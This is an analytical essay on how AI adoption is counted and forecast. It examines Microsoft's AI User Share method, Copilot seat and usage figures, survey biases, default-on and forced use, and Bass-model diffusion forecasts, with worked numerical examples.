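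SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more than wrong ones do. The paper warns that this may fail in adversarial cases, where errors imitate a genuine pattern. An awkward layout could produce the same problem without an adversary. If a copy button sits where people scroll, every answer with a code box will attract accidental copies. Because those copies agree with one another, the filter will not drop them and may even discard the few records that contradict them.

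Recommender systems have used simpler filters for longer. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* drops interactions with a large loss during training, meaning those the model rated least likely. This needs no extra data and can remove a stray click on a film unlike anything else the person watches. But an unusual choice may also be the start of a new interest, and dropping it teaches the system to keep recommending what the person already watches. The filter is also poor at detecting mistakes that the layout makes predictable, because predictable interactions have a small loss. The same is true of forced use, since a model trained on data in which everyone uses a feature will predict that the next person uses it too.

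If users rate items afterwards, a company can check a filter against those ratings. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* trained recommenders once on all recorded interactions and once without those that users later rated badly, then tested both on interactions that users had rated well. Including the badly rated interactions made the recommendations worse. The comparison needs far fewer ratings than training does, but it covers only people who leave ratings.

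### Asking users directly

A survey can detect slips, imposed features and regrets without a model of how each one arises. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks Facebook users, in randomly chosen sessions, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the short video they just saw matches their interests. The survey collects thousands of answers a day, a tiny number compared with the views and likes the app records.

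Meta makes the answers go further by training a small model on top of its main recommender. The small model receives the main model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, and learns how they relate to the survey answers. It can then estimate interest in videos that nobody has been asked about. The researchers compared it with Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest:

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
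| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos judged interesting that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Interesting videos that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Viewers said that more than half of the videos the earlier rules counted as matching their interests did not match them. This shows how much recorded behaviour can differ from what people say they want, but it is not an accident rate, since people may deliberately watch something outside their usual interests. The survey model is better, but more than a third of its positive judgements are still wrong.

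In a live test with over 10 million users, the survey model raised the number of high ratings by 5.4%, reduced the number of low ratings by 6.8%, and raised total engagement by 5.2%. The change in ratings is better evidence of improvement than the change in engagement, because engagement is the signal the survey was supposed to correct.

The main drawbacks of surveys are that they interrupt people and that many people don't answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people want a feature, and 10% of them answer a survey about it but only 2% of the others do. The company will receive 10 favourable answers and 18 unfavourable ones, and conclude that 36% of people want the feature when only 10% do. Meta weights the answers to correct for who responds. Weighting by age or past activity removes this error only if those traits explain why people with different opinions respond at different rates. A survey inside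 the app also misses people who have stopped using the app.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) likewise combines plentiful behavioural data with a small number of questionnaire answers, which it treats as a direct measure of satisfaction. How directly the answers measure satisfaction depends on the question. "Did you mean to open this?" identifies slips, while "Would you turn this off if you could?" is better for a forced feature. On Meta's question about interests, a video that someone opened by accident could score high, and one they chose and enjoyed could score low.

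## How AI adoption is counted

Every published figure for AI adoption depends on a rule about who counts as a user. An office worker may have a Copilot licence that their employer bought, open the program once to get rid of a pop-up, and later tell a pollster that they don't use AI. This worker counts as a user in a tally of paid seats, may count as one in a tally of monthly active users, and counts as a non-user in the survey.

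| Kind of count | What makes someone a user | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installations | The app is on their device | Many never open it | Some use AI only on the web |
| Paid seats | Someone pays for their access | Some licences go unused | Free versions don't count |
| Active users | They have at least one recorded use in a day, week or month | Slips, defaults and required use all count | It covers only one company's product |
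| Tracking of websites and apps | They visit a service on a list | One visit is enough | AI inside other products doesn't count |
| Surveys of people | They say they use AI | People misremember or exaggerate | People hide their use or don't recognise AI |
| Surveys of companies | Their company uses AI somewhere | One department is enough | Managers don't know what staff use |

### Microsoft's AI User Share

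Microsoft publishes an estimate for 147 economies, the AI User Share. It is meant to be the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method, which starts from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless the user opts out. In outline, the formula is

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile factor)

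For the first factor, Microsoft counts the Windows users who visited at least one of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, but the paper sets no minimum amount of AI use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the 90 minutes cover all tracked activity and that a single visit to an AI tool is enough. Someone who works on spreadsheets all month and spends two seconds on a chatbot's home page therefore counts as an AI user.

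Misra and colleagues added the filter because people who rarely use a Windows computer may do most of their browsing elsewhere, and would be wrongly counted as not using AI. But some of them really do use AI less. Suppose 80 of 100 Windows users pass the filter and 40 of those visit an AI service, while only 2 of the other 20 do. The true share of AI users is 42%, but the filtered data gives 50%.

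Microsoft then adjusts for people who opt out of sending data. If a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, it mixes the country's result with the global one:

adjusted share = (a × country's share) + ((1 − a) × global share)

Here a is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average rate. For example, if a country's opt-in rate is half the average, its recorded share is 60%, and the global share is 40%, then the adjusted share is 50%. The adjustment makes estimates from small samples less erratic. But in countries where people are protective of their data, it understates AI use if they are keen on AI and overstates it if they use little. Opt-outs are especially common in parts of Europe.

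The second factor is a rescaled estimate of the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person, not the actual share of people with a desktop device. Microsoft gives the country with the lowest ratio a score of 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile a score of 1. If those two countries have 0.02 and 0.82 devices per person, a country with 0.42 gets 0.55, and the lowest country's score is five times its actual ratio. Misra and colleagues chose the minimum of 0.1 to avoid unrealistically low estimates, but it makes the results for the poorest countries depend heavily on an arbitrary number.

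This affects one of their main conclusions. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access that had enough data, they estimate that an average of 23% of people with internet access use AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. They infer that the main obstacle in those 15 economies is access rather than lack of demand. Countries with little internet access probably also have few computers, so the rescaling may explain some or all of the three-point difference.

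The results for countries without enough data are even weaker. Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia all have an AI User Share of 6.37% because Microsoft gave them the same regional average. Dividing that average by the small share of Burundians who have internet access gives 55%, not far below Singapore's 61%, but this figure is an artefact of the averaging.

### Estimating phone use from computers

Microsoft infers how many people use AI on their phones because its data comes mainly from computers. It multiplies the desktop estimate by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, replacing unusually high ratios with the regional average. It then adds the desktop and mobile users and subtracts the people it expects to be in both groups.

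Suppose 50% of Windows users visit an AI service and the device factor is 0.4. The desktop estimate is then 20%, and if mobile and desktop traffic are equal, the mobile estimate is also 20%. Microsoft assumes that using AI on one device makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on the other, so it expects 4% of people to be in both groups (20% × 20%). It adds the two estimates and subtracts this overlap, which gives 36% of people using AI on at least one device.

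The paper acknowledges that its estimate could be slightly too high because people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone too. The error could be much larger. If exactly the same people used AI on both devices, the true figure in this example would be 20%. The traffic ratio also measures browsing rather than people, so an extra hour on a phone can raise the estimate even if no one new uses AI.

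Misra and colleagues checked their results against other rankings and Google searches for "ChatGPT". The top countries generally did well in other rankings too, and several developing countries with surprisingly high use also had high search interest. This supports the order of the countries more than the percentages, because the order would be the same even if every estimate were twice as high as it should be.

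### The services on the list

The 19 services include ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Google Gemini, Meta.ai and Microsoft Copilot. The list doesn't name AI answers inside search engines, assistants inside messaging apps, or coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. Someone who only reads AI summaries above search results is therefore not counted as an AI user, and someone who only reaches Meta's assistant through WhatsApp's search bar doesn't seem to be either.

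The AI User Share omits search answers that appear whether or not people want them, which keeps much imposed use from inflating the estimate. But many people find these answers useful, and the estimate misses those who use no other AI.

Copilot is the most likely source of accidental and imposed use, because Microsoft installs it on computers by default. The paper doesn't make clear whether opening the Windows app counts as use, since it lists "sites/apps" but describes the telemetry as identifying visits to AI sites. If opening the app does count, the mobile factor makes the resulting error larger.

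Suppose 30% of Windows users visit an AI service on purpose, and 5% of the others open Copilot by mistake. The recorded share is then 33.5%. With a device factor of 0.6 and equal mobile and desktop traffic, the mistakes add 2.1 percentage points to the desktop estimate and 3.4 points to the final AI User Share, which rises from 32.8% to 36.2%. The final increase is larger because Microsoft's method assumes a matching group of phone users, even though they never opened Copilot.

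The 5% figure is invented. Microsoft could settle the matter by publishing the share of AI users who visited Copilot and no other service on the list. It can evidently separate the services, because its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) maps DeepSeek's market share by country.

### From 15.1% to 18.8%

The global estimate has risen in every period so far.

| Period | World | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
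| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 26.3% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 31.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 33.0% |

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's January report, and those for the first quarter of 2026 come from its *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). For the second quarter, the world figure appears in a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), and both figures appear in a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). For the United Arab Emirates, the country with the highest share, RYT9 gives 73.3% and 凤凰网 gives 70.1%. The lower number was Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter, so the Chinese report probably repeated it by mistake.

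More than five billion people are between 15 and 64, so 18.8% of them is about a billion. That total is plausible, since ChatGPT alone had 400 million users by February 2025, according to a count that Misra and colleagues cite. But these billion people may not all use AI regularly.

The table also changes from half-years to quarters, which matters if one visit during a period is enough to count someone as a user. Someone with a 2% chance of visiting an AI service in any month has about an 11% chance of visiting in six months but only a 6% chance in three, so the shorter periods would make growth look smaller than it was. If Microsoft instead averages monthly shares, the change makes little difference. The 90-minute filter applies to each month separately, which suggests monthly shares, but the paper doesn't explain how Microsoft combines the months.

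News reports and Microsoft itself have sometimes described the estimate too loosely. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) presented it as a count of how many people use AI daily. The "stall" in the headline presumably refers to the U.S. rank, which stayed at 21st, since the American share rose by 1.7 percentage points. Microsoft's January report called 16.3% "roughly one in six people worldwide", but the percentage covers only working-age people, who make up about two thirds of the world's population. If nobody younger or older used AI, the share of all people would be closer to one in nine.

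### Copilot seats and Copilot use

The AI User Share combines many companies' products. Published numbers for a single product can differ even more, because companies choose which numbers to announce. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid addition to Microsoft's business office software that can search a company's emails, files and meetings. It costs large companies $30 per employee per month. Many of the same businesses also get Copilot Chat, a more limited version, at no extra charge.

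In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed the number of paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats for the first time. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reported 15 million seats, equal to 3.3% of Microsoft's 450 million commercial subscribers. The total excluded consumer subscriptions and people who used only Copilot Chat.

In July, several technology sites reported that fewer than 4.5% of commercial customers paid for Copilot. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* shows where the number comes from. Microsoft had by then disclosed more than 20 million paid seats, and 20 million out of 450 million seats is 4.4%, so the percentage describes seats rather than customers. A company that buys Copilot for 40 of its 1,000 employees is a paying customer, though only 4% of its seats include Copilot. The share of customers paying for Copilot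 could therefore be much higher than 4.5%.

The same stories reported that only 20–30% of paid seats were in use each week. Digital Trends attributes this figure to surveys cited in "a new report", and Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026) attributes it to "an industry report". Neither names the report or says how many people took part, so the weekly figure is much weaker evidence than the seat count. Multiplying the seat count by this percentage gives 4 to 6 million weekly users, or about 1% of commercial seats. This estimate leaves out Copilot Chat, which Windows Latest says gets plenty of use because it is free and appears automatically.

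The seat count was soon outdated. On its July 29 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid seats, about 6.7% of 450 million commercial seats. The true percentage is probably a little lower, because commercial seats were growing by about 6% a year.

| Measure of Copilot | Latest figure | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid business seats | Over 30 million in July 2026 | Whether employees use them |
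| Weekly use of paid seats | 20–30%, from unnamed surveys reported in July 2026 | Who took part, and when |
| Daily users, as reported in October 2026 | More than five times as many as a year earlier | How many there were to begin with |
| Daily users of the consumer app, as reported in February 2026 | Nearly three times as many as a year earlier | How many there were, and whether they chose the app |

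### What Microsoft says about use

Microsoft describes Copilot's use much more favourably than the unnamed surveys do. On the July call, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams", the company's email and meeting programs. He did not define engagement. Both descriptions could be true if Microsoft averages only over people who open Copilot. For example, a quarter of licence holders might use it each week, and use it as much as others use Outlook.

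Nadella defined "high usage" as monthly active use by more than 80% of a customer's users. Companies now reach this level within days of installing Copilot, where it used to take months. That may reflect a better product, but the first days are also when employees try it out of curiosity or open it during a training session.

Monthly adoption can reach 80% even without much demand. Suppose nobody at a company wants Copilot, but each employee opens it by accident or because of a prompt on 7.4% of working days, or about one day in 14. After 21 working days, about 80% of employees would have opened it at least once (1 − 0.926²¹). Adoption would be 32% if counted weekly and 7.4% if counted daily.

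This assumes that opening Copilot is enough to make someone active. Nadella's remarks don't specify whether it is, or whether an employee who opens the renamed Office app only to find a document counts. Administrators can see usage within their own company, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot usage reports* (2026) announced a default 28-day window for those figures. A window of that length at least always contains the same number of weekdays.

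Growth rates are harder to interpret than totals. Windows Latest's *Copilot for Windows* (2026) listed a tenfold increase in Microsoft 365 Copilot's daily users over the year to early 2026, when there were 15 million paid seats. If the figure covered only paid seats, daily users could have grown from at most 1.5 million to 15 million, but growth from 100,000 to 1 million would also be a tenfold increase.

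The same article reported that daily users of the consumer Copilot app had nearly tripled, which the writer attributed to the app being preinstalled on Windows 11 and elsewhere. Preinstallation could well have contributed, but the article doesn't show how much because it has no comparison with people whose computers came without the app.

In October, Microsoft gave no new totals for Copilot users. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year, and that satisfaction was at a record high. These are good signs for Copilot, and accidental use alone would hardly explain a fivefold rise. But more seats, a new default and a better product could all have contributed, and the growth rate doesn't show how much each did.

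An AI product can have many more users than paying customers. Nadella said in July that GitHub Copilot had 50 million users, while Windows Latest reported 4.7 million paid subscribers, less than a tenth as many. Many of the others presumably use the free version, though the 50 million may also include people who signed up once and never came back.

### When an employer decides

An employee seldom chooses or pays for a business licence. In July, Nadella listed some of the largest buyers, including the bank HSBC, which committed to 200,000 seats, and England's National Health Service, which was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff. Seats cost money, so buying them is good evidence that the employer wants Copilot, but it is no evidence of whether any particular nurse or bank clerk wants it.

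If the employer also requires staff to use AI, active-user counts lose most of their value as evidence of demand. Suppose 98% of the employees who want Copilot use it each month (the hit rate h). Without a requirement, 10% of the others open it anyway (the false-use rate u), and with one, 75% do. If 80% of the staff are active, the share who want it is

(80% − 10%) / (98% − 10%) ≈ 80% without a requirement

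(80% − 75%) / (98% − 75%) ≈ 22% with one

Both companies would come close to what Microsoft describes as high usage. Whether required use is a forced interaction depends on what happens to people who refuse. An employee who can ignore a usage target without consequences has a practical way to avoid the interaction, but one whose performance review depends on the target may not.

Counting tokens gives employees even more room to inflate the total, because a monthly count of active users includes each person at most once, while one person can use any number of tokens. Suppose a company ranks its employees by the number of tokens they use. Someone who wants to top the ranking could give an AI agent a long, pointless task. If five employees use 50 million tokens each this way and 100 others use a million each, those five account for 71% of the total.

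Millward describes "token-maxxing" as maximising the use of tokens at the expense of performance. Nadella said in October that Microsoft didn't want customers to feel they were doing this, because it "doesn't serve anybody's purpose". But Microsoft earns money from consumption. For businesses with up to 300 seats, it planned to turn on usage-based billing by default from December 1, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Resellers could set the limit to zero.

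That default could also change the adoption figures. Microsoft reported that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter ending September 30, before the new default took effect. Later increases will be harder to interpret because they may include businesses that never chose to pay by use and didn't notice the setting had changed.

Required use belongs in some counts of AI adoption. An accountant who has to use the firm's spreadsheet program has still adopted it for the purposes of measuring productivity, electricity use or the software company's revenue, and the same is true of AI. Required use makes a count misleading only when someone treats the count as evidence that people like or want AI.

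### What surveys add

A stray click on an AI feature is unlikely to make someone report in a survey that they use AI. Surveys therefore tend to count fewer non-users as AI users than telemetry does, but they usually miss more of the people who do use AI.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In surveys cited by Misra and colleagues, the Pew Research Center found in early 2024 that 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, and McKinsey found in 2025 that 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of their business. Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI in the first half of 2025. This is close to Pew's figure, but Pew's covers any past use of a single product, while Microsoft's covers use of 19 services over a limited period more than a year later.

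The figure for companies is so much higher mainly because a company has many chances to qualify. Suppose a survey counted a company if even one employee used AI, and each employee independently had a 1% chance of using it. A company with 150 employees would then qualify 78% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰), although only 1% of the workforce used AI. McKinsey's question is stricter because it is about business functions, but it also doesn't measure how many employees use AI or how often.

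People can answer a survey about AI use wrongly without meaning to, because they may read the summary above their search results every day without knowing that a language model wrote it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people use a chatbot and another 400 only read such summaries. If those 400 don't think of the summaries as AI, a survey would find 30% adoption, while a search company that counts everyone who saw a summary could report 70% or more. Asking about named features, with a picture of each, would show how much of the gap comes from people not recognising AI. Researchers could also ask whether people would turn each feature off.

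### People whom the counts miss

Employees may hide their use of AI because their employer forbids it or because they worry that colleagues will think less of their work. Someone who uses a personal chatbot account at work doesn't appear in the employer's licence figures and may deny using AI in a staff survey. If 40% of employees use AI and a quarter of those users deny it, the survey will find 30%. An anonymous survey by an outside organisation should be more accurate, because an honest answer carries less risk.

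The AI User Share can include some of this hidden use, since a visit to ChatGPT from a Windows computer counts no matter who pays for the account. But it doesn't include visits from computers that send no telemetry, and it accounts for employees who switch to their own phones to avoid detection only through the mobile factor. If many people do this, the ratio of mobile to desktop use will be higher for AI than for the web in general, and Microsoft's method will undercount them.

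The fixed list also makes the estimate miss people who use AI only through a coding tool, a search engine or a program that runs a model in the background, however much they rely on it. Default-on features are common in these products, so counting all such use would include unwanted use along with genuine use.

The age limits also exclude some users. Misra and colleagues partly justify the upper limit of 64 with an early 2024 Pew survey, which found that only 6% of older Americans had tried ChatGPT. This argument weakens as more older people take up AI. Leaving out older users makes the total number of AI users too low, though it doesn't affect the percentage for working-age people.

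## How errors in the counts change forecasts of AI diffusion

A diffusion forecast uses past user counts to predict a date, such as the year when half the population will use AI. An error of a few percentage points in one count can move that date by years, because forecasters project the growth between counts into the future.

### The S-shaped curve and the Bass model

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as non-users run out. A chart of the share of people who have adopted therefore looks like a stretched S. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, trace the theory to Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. In 1969, Frank Bass turned it into an equation that forecasters still use:

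dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the share of potential adopters who have adopted so far. The rest adopt at a rate of p + qF, where p comes from outside influences such as advertising and qF comes from imitating existing users. Suppose p is 0.02 a year and q is 0.4. When 10% have adopted, the other 90% adopt at a rate of 6% a year, which adds about 5.4 percentage points a year. New adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or about 7.1 years here.

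Both p and q describe people who decide one by one, so neither fits a default-on launch, in which an update switches on an AI panel for millions of people at once, on a date the company chooses. A forecaster who fits the equation to the resulting jump will get a larger p or q, which inflates the forecast for every later year. *Too Human to Model* (2025) notes that a higher p makes the curve's turning point come earlier. In the example, doubling p to 0.04 moves the peak from 7.1 years to 5.2.

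The equation also assumes that every adopter influences others, but someone who has never noticed the panel is unlikely to recommend it. If 14.4% of people have chosen a product and a default adds another 8 percentage points, the same p and q predict 8.5 points of new adopters a year instead of 6.6.

Langrené and colleagues describe two extensions to the basic model that could help. One subtracts adopters who stop, and the other separates first purchases from repeat purchases. Without these extensions, someone who opens an AI panel once by accident remains an adopter forever. To use them for AI, forecasters would need to know how many people tried a feature once and never returned, and companies rarely publish that number.

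Early forecasts can fail even when the counts are accurate. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model to the early adoption of home solar panels, which people almost always buy deliberately. The early data had not yet formed an S-shaped curve, and the model's predictions for later quarters were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of individual households' decisions.

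### How one launch moves the forecast

The logistic curve is the Bass model with p set to 0, so people adopt only by imitation. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the log-odds, ln(F/(1 − F)), rise in a straight line with slope q and reach zero when F is 50%. A forecaster can therefore fit a line to the log-odds of past counts and extend it to zero to estimate when adoption will reach 50%.

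Suppose the share of people who choose to use an AI assistant grows from 10% to 12% to 14.4% in three yearly counts. The log-odds rise from −2.20 to −1.78, or about 0.21 a year. At that rate, they will reach zero, a share of 50%, 8.6 years after the last count. Now suppose that turning the assistant on by default adds 8 percentage points to the measured share by including people who didn't choose to use it. The table shows how the line through the first and last counts depends on when the default was in place.

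| Default in place | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly slope in log-odds | Years from last count to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 10% | 12% | 14.4% | 0.21 | 8.6 |
| Third year only | 10% | 12% | 22.4% | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| All three years | 18% | 20% | 22.4% | 0.14 | 9.1 |
| First two years only | 18% | 20% | 14.4% | −0.13 | Never |

A launch just before the last count more than doubles the apparent growth rate and makes the forecast date six years earlier. If the same 8 points were in the counts from the start, growth looks slower than it is, because a rise from 18% to 22.4% is proportionally smaller than one from 10% to 14.4%. If the company removes the default before the last count, use of the assistant seems to be falling even though chosen use grew by 20% that year.

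A forecaster can catch the first error by waiting. The line with a slope of 0.48 predicts 31.8% for the fourth year, but the count will be 25.2% if chosen use stays on its path and the 8 points remain. After the fifth year, a line through the counts since the launch reaches 50% in another 5.9 years, fairly close to the correct 6.6 years for chosen use. But companies keep adding AI to more products, so forecasters may never get two years without a launch.

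The forecaster must also decide where the curve levels off. The example assumes that everyone could eventually use the assistant, but Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people worldwide lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. Use could stop growing at half the population, however steep the curve looks now.

### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

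Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history and says that more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools in less than three years. That total is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's AI User Share for the first half of 2025, which was 15.1% of working-age people, or about 800 million. Microsoft may have applied the 15.1% to people of all ages, which would give about 1.2 billion, or it may have counted everyone who had ever tried an AI tool.

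The research group Epoch AI made a more careful case in *After the ChatGPT Moment* (July 2025), which fitted a trend to how long notable technologies took to reach American households. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, the trend predicts about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 to reach 30%. ChatGPT's weekly users reached 10% of the US population in just under two years and 30% about six months later.

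Comparing households that bought a refrigerator with individuals who opened a free app favors the app, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the match isn't exact. But accidental and imposed use probably can't explain the gap, because ChatGPT is mostly a separate service that people have to open. Even if a third of its weekly users had not wanted it, it would still have reached 20% in about two and a half years, far ahead of the trend.

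Such comparisons measure the wrong thing, according to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a feature overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

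They also criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Instagram needed its users' friends to join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. A better comparison for default-on AI may be a software update. According to Epoch AI, Apple's iOS 18 reached half of eligible iPhones in about five weeks, but that speed isn't evidence of unusually strong demand.

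ChatGPT's growth in 2025 weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, which was that it had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its first surge. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that weekly users doubled from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August. Average daily time in the app also rose between March and November, reaching 17 minutes for ChatGPT users (up 6%) and 11 minutes for Gemini users (up about 120%).

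Other measures of depth still support the two critics. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI in the United States at 62% in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, about 16% of everyone surveyed, use it every day. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses US Census Bureau data from November 2025 to January 2026 and finds that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

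The debate continued in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. They list the pace of diffusion among the questions that need better evidence. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the technology scholar Lee Vinsel calls adoption so far "totally normal", because people hear about a tool, try it and keep it if it helps. When employers force staff to use AI, Vinsel treats the managers as the decision-makers. On that view, HSBC's commitment to 200,000 Copilot seats is one adoption decision, and a model that counts it as 200,000 people imitating each other will overestimate q, the imitation coefficient.

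Much of the disagreement is about what "diffusion" means. There is strong evidence that people have taken up chatbots unusually quickly, but much weaker evidence on how much AI has changed their work. Accidental and forced interactions mainly weaken claims that add up users of every AI product. They can also distort measures of how deeply people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Many of those people got a thinking model without asking for one.

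### Which forecasts depend on user counts

*Toward a new AI winter* (2026) found only a few quantitative models of how AI spreads. One applies the Bass model to AI patents, and another covers more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Stray clicks can't affect patent counts, but patents show what companies invent rather than what people use.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) relies more on user counts. It uses a q of 0.8 to predict that people will quickly take up voice and AI input, and cites ChatGPT's first 100 million users as support. If q is measured per year, the number of users would more than double each year at first. But the paper credits this q to a 2022 publication, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so the value probably reflects little or no use of modern chatbots. The paper sensibly limits the prediction to how soon people install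 and try the tools. It notes that physicians adopted AI note-takers within months, but their institutions took 18 to 24 months to reorganise their paperwork.

Epoch AI forecast business adoption by fitting an S-curve to company-card data from Ramp, a financial technology firm. In those data, the share of US businesses paying for AI was approaching 40% in mid-2025, and the curve reached about 80% by 2028. Paying for AI is better evidence of demand than opening a panel, although the data still include forgotten renewals. The choice of businesses may affect the forecast more than these counting errors. Epoch AI warned that Ramp's customers may be early adopters. In the later Census data, only 18% of firms used AI, and 22% expected to use it within six months.

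Default-on features matter most for totals that include AI inside existing products. Epoch AI attributes Meta AI's reported 1 billion monthly users largely to its integration into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and says it is hard to know how many were "accidental one-time triggers" rather than deliberate users. Epoch AI's survey of Americans found far less use of Meta AI than of ChatGPT or Gemini, but WhatsApp is more popular elsewhere. Adding that billion to a series that previously covered only standalone chatbots will produce a jump like the one in the third year of the example.

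Revenue forecasts have a different weakness, because revenue can include payments from people who have forgotten to cancel their subscriptions. In August 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) was $13 billion and growing 4.3-fold a year, which implied about $21 billion by the end of the year. By mid-December it was $19 billion. Epoch AI considered this roughly on trend, though growth from $13 billion to $19 billion in about four months is only about threefold a year. Consumer subscriptions brought in at least 70% of revenue in July, so some of it presumably came from people who had forgotten to cancel. If they account for the same 5% of revenue every year, the total is too high but the growth rate is correct. A new bundle or a harder cancellation process would change that share and distort the growth rate too.

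Forecasts of computing demand should include unwanted use, because an AI summary that nobody reads still takes computing power and electricity. User numbers are a poor guide to this demand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a 50-fold rise in tokens between November 2023 and October 2024, while ChatGPT's users grew about threefold at most. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. Unwanted use is a problem for these forecasts only if it might suddenly stop, for example because a company turns off a default feature that costs too much to run.

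Many forecasts of explosive AI progress don't use adoption data. They depend on whether AI can automate AI research, which evaluators usually judge by tasks with easily checked answers. Kapoor and colleagues object that AI does much worse on open-ended research than on such tasks. Whoever is right, accidental clicks have no direct effect on the test scores. But they could affect a later forecast of how soon businesses will adopt the new systems, if that forecast relies on inflated adoption figures.

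### When a default creates lasting users

People often discover useful things because someone else introduced them. If many of the people added by a default keep using the product, the default is a real cause of diffusion. A forecaster who treats them all as errors, as the example has so far, and subtracts them will predict too little use.

There is good evidence that this happens. In the search-engine experiment described earlier, a paid trial of Bing led some committed Google users to choose Bing afterwards. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same of AI. In its model, people first try a separate chatbot and then benefit from help inside the tools they already use, which raises the adoption curve. It cites research on how interruptions disrupt work, because an assistant inside a document saves people from switching to another program.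 Someone who would never have opened a chatbot may find that an AI button beside their spreadsheet saves them an hour a week.

Microsoft's account of South Korea also suggests that brief exposure can have lasting effects. In April 2025, ChatGPT pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli went viral there and brought in millions of first-time users. Microsoft says its engagement data suggests that many of them explored other uses after the trend faded. Adoption has kept rising since, and RYT9 reports that South Korea had the largest increase of any country in the second quarter of 2026, at 3.5 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about defaults, because people chose to make the pictures. ChatGPT also became much better at Korean at about the same time, and the government was promoting AI.

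People can keep using a default they don't prefer. Langrené and colleagues retell Rogers's example of the QWERTY keyboard, which was designed in the 1870s to stop typewriters from jamming. The Dvorak layout of 1932, which they describe as much better to use, never caught on, even though computers don't jam. Someone forecasting keyboard sales in 1935 would have been right to count QWERTY's reluctant users, but wrong to treat them as satisfied when forecasting what people would pay for a different layout.

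A fast start can also fade. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Threads, Meta's text-based social network, which used Instagram's existing audience to grow as fast as ChatGPT or faster but then became "something of a dud". (It still has a large audience, so the description is debatable.)

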